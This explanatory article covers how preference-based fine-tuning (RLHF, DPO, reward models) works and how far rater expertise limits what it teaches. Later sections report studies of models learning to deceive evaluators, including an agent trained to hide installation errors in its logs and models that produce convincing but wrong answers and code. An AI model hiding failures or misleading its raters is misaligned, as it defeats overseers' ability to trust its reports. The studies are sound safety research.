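# What preference-based fine-tuning can and cannot teach models beyond rater expertise

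## How models are trained on human preferences

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model so that it produces answers that judges prefer. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After its initial training, it continues whatever text it receives, but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Developers train it to do these things in a later phase called post-training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. RLHF became famous after OpenAI credited it when releasing ChatGPT in late 2022.

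Raters, also called annotators or labellers, need only recognise the better of two answers, not write it. This makes the method cheap and widely applicable, but it also means that raters may be judging answers to questions they could not have answered themselves. What a model can learn from these judgements depends partly on how the training works.

### From text prediction to comparisons

In pretraining, engineers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. OpenAI's public summary of training content for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra lists more than ten trillion tokens of text, including web pages, reference works, source code, data from partnerships and synthetic text.

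Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a pretrained model continues the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's untuned model, generates George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, generates Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Both models produce the correct name, but post-training changed the text that follows it.

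Training on human comparisons predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. They trained simulated robots and Atari game players on contractors' choices between pairs of clips. The contractors read one or two sentences about the task, then watched clips lasting a second or two, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

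Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 and set out the method that later work built on. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues claimed that the model fitted the stated preferences of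 a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, but not that it captured human values in general.

### The reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model generates. Contractors couldn't read nearly that many answers, so a reward model supplies the scores. To build one, engineers usually start from the fine-tuned language model and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer.

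The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

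Only differences in score enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that adding to every score an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training aims at. A high reward therefore means only that an answer is preferred to the alternatives for the same prompt. A rater who picks the less misleading of two false answers produces data of the same form as one who picks the clearer of two true answers.

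The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that raters sometimes choose the lower-scoring answer, and do so less often as the gap in scores widens. Christiano and colleagues added a flat 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the difference is obvious. Both versions treat errors as random, so the errors average out with enough data. But if most raters share a misconception or consistently favour a confident tone, the reward model cannot distinguish this from a real difference in quality, and it will give a higher score to the answer that fits their bias. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, treats Bradley-Terry as an assumption that may not hold. Each rater may have their own reward function, but a single score has to reproduce the choices of the whole population.

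Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted those labellers' choices with 72% accuracy and the remaining group's with 70%.

### The training objective

With a reward model in hand, the language model can practise. It generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model in training is the policy, π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. Left to maximise reward alone, the policy would wander into text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model π_ref. The objective is to maximise

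E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E is the average over prompts and over the answers that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's and is zero when the two agree. β is a positive number that sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase reward. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) starts from the same objective and the same Bradley-Terry loss, so the formulation has remained in use through several generations of models.

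The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π* is the best possible policy, exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one. The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

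Lowering β strengthens the influence of the raters' judgement, whether that judgement is right or wrong. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the right one a point higher. The right answer rises to 23% with β at 1, and to 86% with β at 0.25. If the raters are mistaken and the wrong answer scores a point higher, the right answer falls to 4% with β at 1, and to 0.2% with β at 0.25.

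The solution also depends heavily on the probabilities that the reference model assigns. If it gives an answer a one-in-a-billion chance, that answer's reward must exceed a near-certain rival's by about 21 times β for the two to become equally likely. An answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Real language models give almost every string some tiny probability, but in practice the algorithm learns from answers that the policy generates, and the policy will hardly ever generate such an unlikely one. This limit loosens when developers repeat the process, using each tuned policy as the next reference model, because the shifts compound.

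Nobody can compute the solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning approximates it by trial and adjustment. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that trains an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect. Many recent systems drop that model and instead compare several answers to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward r(x, y) in terms of the policy, as β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses differences between rewards on the same prompt, so the extra term, which contains Z(x), cancels. The probability of each human choice then depends only on the policy and the reference model. Engineers can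 therefore train the policy directly on the rater's pairs, raising the relative probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the other, with larger adjustments where the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training. However, DPO needs the same comparisons as RLHF and relies on the same assumption about the people who make them.

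### Other judges

Preference judgments can also come from a language model. In 2022 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced constitutional AI, in which a language model receives a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Training then proceeds as it would with human choices. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has less noise but more bias. This understates human bias when raters share a misconception, but the distinction is useful because more data reduces noise without reducing bias.

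A rubric, a written list of criteria for a particular prompt, gives the AI judge a more definite basis for scoring. One of Lambert's examples is for a prompt requesting five mysterious ancient artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its ten criteria are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are looser principles about style. One of the ten covers accuracy, along with clarity and good organisation. When an answer can be checked mechanically, developers can instead use a verifiable reward, in which a program scores the answer without anyone's opinion by running code against tests or comparing the final number with the known solution.

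AI labs now combine these methods in different proportions. According to Lambert, the published recipes for the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 include DPO. NVIDIA mixes human preference data from the contractor Scale AI with feedback from language models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, and still lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes alignment gains to changes ranging from what goes into the pretraining data to how answers are graded during reinforcement learning.

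The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has moved furthest from the 2022 recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the laboratory stopped using reward models that output only a number. Rules and test cases grade the tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the model being trained judges its own answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek uses only a small, varied set of human annotations. One weakness is that the model may have the same blind spots when judging as when answering, and Lambert cites work in which models favoured their own answers over those of other models. DeepSeek also trains more than ten specialist models separately, then trains a single final model to match their output probabilities, so any human judgement used to train the specialists reaches the final model indirectly.

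### Four senses of "teaching"

"Teaches," when applied to training on human preferences, can refer to several different achievements, which require different evidence.

Teaching a model can mean adding knowledge, so that it can answer a question that no prompt or sampling method could have got it to answer before. Comparisons provide little information for this. A strict ranking of nine answers carries at most about 18.5 bits, so the rankings used to train InstructGPT, on 33,000 prompts, contained less than 80 kilobytes of human judgement in total. A few bits can still matter, for example when a model is evenly split between two doses of a drug and a rater who knows which is safe can settle the question with one comparison.

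Teaching a model can also mean eliciting knowledge it already has, as when Tülu 3 answers the question about 2006 and stops. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute raised the average benchmark score of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 by changing little except its post-training. Such gains could occur even if the model learnt few new facts. Distinguishing elicitation from new knowledge requires finding out what the model could do before post-training with the best available prompting.

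Preference-based fine-tuning can also instill habits, which are regular ways of responding, such as a warm tone, a bulleted list, a hedge or a refusal. A habit can appear in true and false answers alike. If raters like thorough answers, the model may become thorough about everything, including subjects it gets wrong. A way of responding that appears even where it doesn't help is evidence of a habit.

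Finally, teaching can confer a social standing. A medical licence, for example, lets patients, colleagues and courts demand that a doctor give reasons for a diagnosis, correct mistakes and face a penalty for negligence, though it adds nothing to what she knows. This standing consists in how other people treat a speaker, so measuring the speaker's answers is not enough to establish it, even if they are all accurate.

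## What a rater must know to judge an answer

To choose between two answers about who was US president in 2006, a rater needs to remember the name or have a minute to look it up. To choose between two doses of a drug, the same rater needs some pharmacology, or a reliable reference and the time to read it. Rater competence, meaning how reliably a rater prefers the better answer, therefore depends on the situation as well as the person. For a pair of answers it is a probability:

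c = P( rater prefers the better answer | question, answers, time, tools )

A rater who guesses has a competence of 0.5. A rater falls below 0.5 when some bias pulls them towards the worse answer. The same person can be close to 1 when judging whether an answer is the length the user asked for and close to 0.5 when judging whether the dose in it is safe. Five minutes with a reference book of drugs and doses could raise the second figure a good deal.

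### Noise and values

Carelessness also produces wrong choices, but the usual quality checks detect it much better than they detect ignorance, because raters can pay attention and agree with each other but still be wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in model answers and planted some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rated the planted answer lower over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They also agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet in a second experiment with a similar set-up, crowdworkers missed many factual errors that the researchers found.

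Adding more raters helps only if they are right more often than wrong. Suppose 101 raters judge independently and the majority decides. The majority is right about 98% of the time if each rater is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes independence, which is optimistic for raters, who may all run the same search and read the same page.

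Two raters can also disagree over values without either being incompetent. They can agree on every fact about two answers while one prefers the blunt answer and the other the gentle one. The formula above assumes that one answer is better, but a rater's competence is undefined until someone decides what "better" means for the task.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The contractors who judged the simulated robot's backflips didn't need to know how to program a backflip. Raters may also be able to judge written answers they couldn't have written themselves, depending on what they have to check.

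Someone who has never solved a sudoku can check a completed one in a few minutes. They confirm that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. If the answer also claims that this is the only solution, that claim is harder to check, because the completed grid doesn't show whether others exist. The rater has to search for them or follow a proof that there are none.

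In a legal memo on whether a former employee may join a competitor, some errors are easier to catch than others. With a legal database, a rater can quickly confirm that the cited cases exist. But the rater must read each case to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and search again to find out whether a later court overruled it. The most serious flaw may be a case that the memo leaves out. To notice that, the rater must already know this area of law or repeat the research, which takes nearly as much work as writing the memo. A layperson with five minutes can't do most of this checking and will mostly be judging how well the memo is written.

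A rater judging a treatment plan can check the dose against a formulary and the drugs against the patient's recorded allergies. Whether the plan suits the patient depends on facts outside the text and on events that haven't happened yet. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) interviewed three psychiatrists who had rated AI responses to people describing mental health problems. One pointed out that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now and delay treatment for years. Another said that the same reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that each rater imagines a different patient. "There's no blood test for a good response," they added. Unlike a rater, a treating doctor can watch the patient and change the plan at the next appointment.

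So the claim holds when everything that makes an answer right is visible in the answer and the rater has a complete test for it. Most long answers have some parts that meet these conditions and others that fall far short, and the rater gives a single preference for the whole answer.

### What the judgement is for

How much a rater needs to know also depends on what developers want to use the judgement for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for it: extension, evidence and authority.

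In the extension role, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. If the designers think a rater got one wrong, they can overrule the rater, because the aim was to reproduce the designers' view. In the evidence role, a rater's judgement gives the designers a reason to change their minds, which it would be irrational to ignore. In the authority role, the raters' decision gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are. Coyne has in mind a random or representative group of the public, a "mini-legislature" whose decisions the company has agreed to respect even when it disagrees.

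How a rater judges whether a chatbot's reply is harmful depends on the rater's role. A rater who applies the designers' views asks whether the company would consider the reply harmful. A rater who provides evidence asks whether the reply would in fact hurt someone, or whether most people in the community would consider it harmful. A rater with authority helps decide what the system may say.

These tasks call for different abilities. Extension requires knowing how the designers would judge an answer, which is why OpenAI set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its own researchers when choosing contractors for InstructGPT. Authority requires a fair selection procedure, and admitting only specialists would undermine the panel's claim to represent the public. A representative sample of a community's members can provide evidence about what the community believes, and they need no special training.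 Expertise matters most when the judgement is evidence about facts, such as, in Coyne's example, whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine.

The roles overlap when the designers want answers to be true, because a rater who extends their views then needs enough expertise to judge what is true. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked for answers that were truthful as well as helpful and harmless, so part of the contractors' task was factual. But testing contractors by their agreement with researchers can establish factual competence only on questions where the researchers know the facts. Coyne notes that people exposed to a harm may recognise it when outsiders don't, so relevant knowledge need not come with a degree.

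### What raters reward when they cannot check

When checking takes effort, people tend to judge by what is easy to see. In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They collected crowdworkers' judgements of 1,500 answers to prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers also carefully labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

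Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap widened for assertive answers and narrowed for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written in the models' ordinary style, while the crowdworkers found more. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), although this may partly be because better answers sound more assured. The "experts" were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. The models date from 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the experiment is still good evidence that tone affects what readers notice.

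*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes in the spring of 2025. Voters put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and chose the answer they preferred. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes.

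Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, which means that one more unit of each on the study's normalised scale went with odds of winning about 1.34 and 1.31 times as high, respectively. Citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. Still, if most voters had opened the links, supporting citations would probably have counted for noticeably more than irrelevant ones. The voters had the links on the screen, but access to a tool raises competence only if people use it, and a rater paid per comparison may have even less reason to click than someone with a question of their own.

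Miroyan and colleagues found that voters also favoured longer answers, though the effect was less than half as strong on simple factual questions. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Length may sway programmers too. In a 2023 study by Kabir and others, cited by Hosking and colleagues, participants preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over a human's 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

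This doesn't make ordinary users incompetent in general. Miroyan and colleagues argue that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. When three expert annotators judged 100 sampled conversations, they agreed with the users on 68% of the conversations without a tie, compared with the 50% expected by chance. We can't tell from this figure who was right when they disagreed. An annotator may have caught a mistake that the user missed, or the user may have known that the response the annotator preferred answered a different question.

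### Hiring experts

The obvious remedy is to hire raters who know the subject. The contractors for InstructGPT were educated generalists. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's survey figures, which show that 53% of the respondents had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 37% had a master's and none had a doctorate. The case for specialists has since grown stronger. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. It also reports that people with the expertise to judge long answers are notoriously hard to hire.

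It is also often unclear who counts as an expert. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning papers that mentioned experts or non-experts in their titles and found that 51 gave no explicit criteria for the label. In 29 papers, they could not infer a definition from the research design either. Papers that did state a basis usually cited a qualification or a job. Díaz and Smith describe a study by Patton and others in which social work graduate students and community members labelled tweets that might predict violence. The community members were the more competent raters for this task because they recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed, despite the students' formal training and coaching from the community members.

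Commercial labelling platforms now recruit people with master's and doctoral degrees. Pota interviewed such workers for *Expertise as Proxy* and reports that platforms grant expert status opaquely and revoke it arbitrarily. He also argues that the process depends on reviewers agreeing on one solution. This suits science and engineering, where there is usually a correct answer, but in the humanities it reduces expertise to remembering facts.

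Mental health is a harder test because the raters were clearly qualified. In Jafari and colleagues' study, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each responded to 90 messages invented to read as if they came from people with symptoms of varying severity. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the rating scales in a 90-minute session. Each then scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written them.

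The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses:

ICC = V_responses / ( V_responses + V_raters + V_residual )

V_responses is the variance between responses, V_raters is the variance due to some raters scoring consistently higher than others, and V_residual is the remaining variance, including that from raters ranking the responses differently. If the psychiatrists all agreed on the score for every response, the ICC would be 1. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The highest single-rater ICC was 0.295, for active listening. The lowest was 0.087, for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which covers how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system. On that factor, only about 9% of the variation in scores reflected differences between responses,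 and averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised its ICC to 0.223.

The interviews explain much of that figure. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4.

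Jafari and colleagues conclude that reward models trained on such labels would learn the raters' idiosyncrasies as much as real differences in quality. This is slightly stronger than their data support, because the psychiatrists scored responses, whereas preference-based fine-tuning uses comparisons. The ICC counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, but a stricter rater may still put the same response first. The psychiatrists' priorities do suggest that their choices would differ too. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat. These two could easily make opposite choices between such a reply and a warmer, slightly riskier one.

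Experts may not be able to say what they are looking for. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine specialists in language technology and IT had given to business proposals. They edited the model's parameters using each expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria reduced the share of exactly matching scores for seven of the nine experts, in one case from 32% to 18%. The researchers suggest that the experts could not put part of their judgement into words. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalising. The model, with only 8 billion parameters, may also have made poor use of the descriptions. Exact matches were most common on technical validity, at 36% on average, and least common on innovativeness,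 at 4%.

Experts sometimes score the same answer differently at different times. When Lin and colleagues asked for new scores about three months later, 37.5% were unchanged, 37.5% had risen by a point and 25% had fallen by a point. All three figures are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists rated each response only once, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement among them came from this kind of inconsistency.

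### Disagreement as information

Both studies suggest that disagreement between experts may tell developers something about the question, rather than show that the experts are unreliable. Averaging their scores would lose that information. Lin and colleagues argue that professionals can apply different but reasonable standards to the same proposal. Jafari and colleagues describe the average of their psychiatrists' scores as a compromise that matches no one's clinical judgement. They recommend recording each score along with the rater's approach to care, and sending a human the cases that divide experts most. In their data, experts disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about responses on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. González Barman and colleagues make a broader argument from the philosophy of science, that comparing different standpoints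 exposes assumptions that people with the same standpoint overlook.

The reply is convincing for boundaries. Whether a chatbot must say in every response that it is not a professional is a question about how chatbots should behave, and both psychiatrists' positions are defensible. Even if most psychiatrists agreed on an answer, that would not settle the question as a matter of fact. In Coyne's terms, the company can settle it by extension or hand it to a panel with authority.

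It is less convincing for the likelihood of harm, where the ICC was only 0.161. A likelihood rating is a prediction, and if two psychiatrists make very different predictions about the same users, at least one of them is wrong, even if no one can yet tell which. The experts may have disagreed partly because they were also relying on a general impression. Their scores for the severity of harm and for its likelihood had a correlation of 0.91, even though a severe harm can be very unlikely. Recording both predictions preserves useful evidence of uncertainty, but only data on what happens to users could show whose predictions deserve more weight.

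Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings of different qualities, with raters chosen for each, instead of one overall judgement. For a treatment plan, a pharmacist could check the dose, people who have lived with the illness could judge whether the wording is humiliating, and a representative panel could decide how often the system must say that it is not a doctor. This costs more than a single comparison, and someone still has to decide how much each judgement counts when they conflict.

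## What models learn when raters are wrong

Even carefully recruited raters sometimes choose the worse answer. The harm depends less on how many mistakes they make than on whether most of them make the same one. Random errors largely average out, but training on systematic errors can make a model worse at questions it already answers correctly.

### The direction of error

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the reference model gives the right one 90% of the time, so its odds of being right are 9 to 1. As before, c is rater competence, here the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the right answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the right answer's lead in reward is ln( c / (1 − c) ), which is negative if most choices are wrong. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by exp( lead / β ), which gives

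odds after training = odds before training × ( c / (1 − c) )^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent formula and reports that developers usually set β, the weight on staying close to the reference model, between 0.01 and 0.1.

If raters prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time, its reward exceeds the right answer's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 57. A model that was right 90% of the time before tuning is then right only about 14% of the time. If raters instead prefer the right answer 55% of the time, the same model ends up right more than 98% of the time, even though the raters are wrong in 45% of comparisons.

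| Raters prefer the right answer | Model is right after training (β = 0.1) | Model is right after training (β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | almost never |
| 49% | 86% | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 51% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 55% | 98.5% | over 99.99% |

At β = 0.01, a 51% majority for the wrong answer does as much damage as a 60% majority does at β = 0.1.

The example assumes that training reaches the best possible policy, that only two answers exist, and that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly. Real training only approximates these conditions. Real answers also differ in wording and length, and a text's probability falls roughly exponentially with length. The reference model is therefore likely to give two particular texts very different probabilities, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. A reward model's scores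 on one question also depend partly on what it learned from others, so good judgements on other questions may correct a mistake on this one, or bad judgements may spread.

Random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time and a coin flip replaces half of their labels. Then c falls to 0.65, and at β = 0.1 the tuned model is still right more than 99.9% of the time. Experiments on reward models show a similar tolerance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the training labels randomised, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. It fell to 53%, close to chance, only when every label was random. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety questions. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024)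 swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of pairs and also found reward models fairly robust.

A shared bias does not average out in this way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may lean the same way on certain kinds of prompt. In one example, the bias raises the preference for an answer from 50% to 53%. If the two answers start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the formula above implies that the favoured answer would then appear 77% of the time.

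Training amplifies the majority's choice whatever the reason raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons, and that much of this is probably noise. Amplification is useful for noise because it works like a majority vote. But if 80% of people prefer one political answer and 20% another, a model trained with β = 0.1 will give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

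Slocum and colleagues propose a modified objective that can keep the model's answers closer to the proportions in which people prefer them. This would limit the damage when most raters are wrong, but also the benefit when most are right, so developers still need to know which is the case. At the most proportional setting, their formula gives 45% right answers instead of 14% when raters are wrong 60% of the time. When raters are right 55% of the time, it gives 60% instead of 98.5%, which is worse than the 90% the reference model started with.

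### Failures that raters cannot see

Raters who share no prejudice can still all make the same mistake if they see the same incomplete record. This is common when a model runs commands or searches the web as an agent and raters see only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training rewards in such cases.

They distinguish the true value of what the model did, G, from the value a rater would expect after seeing only the record, G_obs. There are two ways for these to differ:

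overestimation error: E⁺ = max( 0, G_obs − G )

underestimation error: E⁻ = max( 0, G − G_obs )

With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF finds the policy that looks best to raters, which is the one with the highest average G_obs. Lang and colleagues compare it with the policy that is truly best, which has the highest average G. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the truly best policy and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows overjustification if it is worse than the truly best policy but has a lower average underestimation error, so it loses real value by making its good work more visible to raters.

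Their theorem applies when the same events always produce the same record. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the former must show at least one of the two faults. This is because average apparent value equals average true value plus average E⁺ minus average E⁻, so a policy that looks better while being worse must have a larger average E⁺, a smaller average E⁻ or both.

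One example is an agent installing graphics drivers and CUDA, a software package for programming graphics chips. The rater reads a log of the session. If the CUDA installation fails, the log shows an error unless the agent has added a short instruction that discards error messages. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could therefore mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried to install CUDA. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, they rate that log above one with an error, and training rewards hiding the error. In a simulation where the rater considered the two explanations equally likely, ordinary RLHF trained the agent to hide errors.

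More suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default. A rater who assumes that a missing entry means the agent did nothing will reward long, detailed logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

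These are toy problems with simulated raters, but they show that errors need not come from faulty reasoning. In three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had missed the best policy, the learning algorithm found it when told exactly what the rater could see and believed. But this information can't always help. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the rater would have minded the missing messages.

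### Do models learn to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this kind of effect in human evaluators. Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

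The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages, and the other was based on people's votes on general chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

After training, evaluators approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. On QuALITY, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model and by nearly as much with the general one. On APPS, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and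 some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of this. In the QuALITY experiments, the reward model scored arguments about a passage without seeing the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which in almost 90% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to be correct, though it could still learn to sound plausible.

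Chandna and colleagues corrected only the experiment with the general reward model and did not reproduce the effect. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer base model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 50% to more than 70%. When they kept the other changes and shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern may also have depended on the older model or the prompts. Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the passage deliberately, because a rater with little time can't check a long text either, and that many training systems shorten their inputs.

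The re-examination did not repeat the study with people, and it gives no reason to doubt that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs from these particular models. This is evidence that training on a reward signal that can't detect errors can produce text that also misleads people who have the passage in front of them. For QuALITY, however, the study no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF does this by itself, since a developer would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about. The programming result is unresolved, because the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and nobody has published a corrected run.

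Another experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this reading. When they rewarded the model for actual correctness, it became more accurate, and its errors misled evaluators far less often.

### When a few users are easily influenced

Carroll had earlier found stronger evidence of manipulation in a setting where the approval came from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The conversations covered therapy, booking travel, political questions, and advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.

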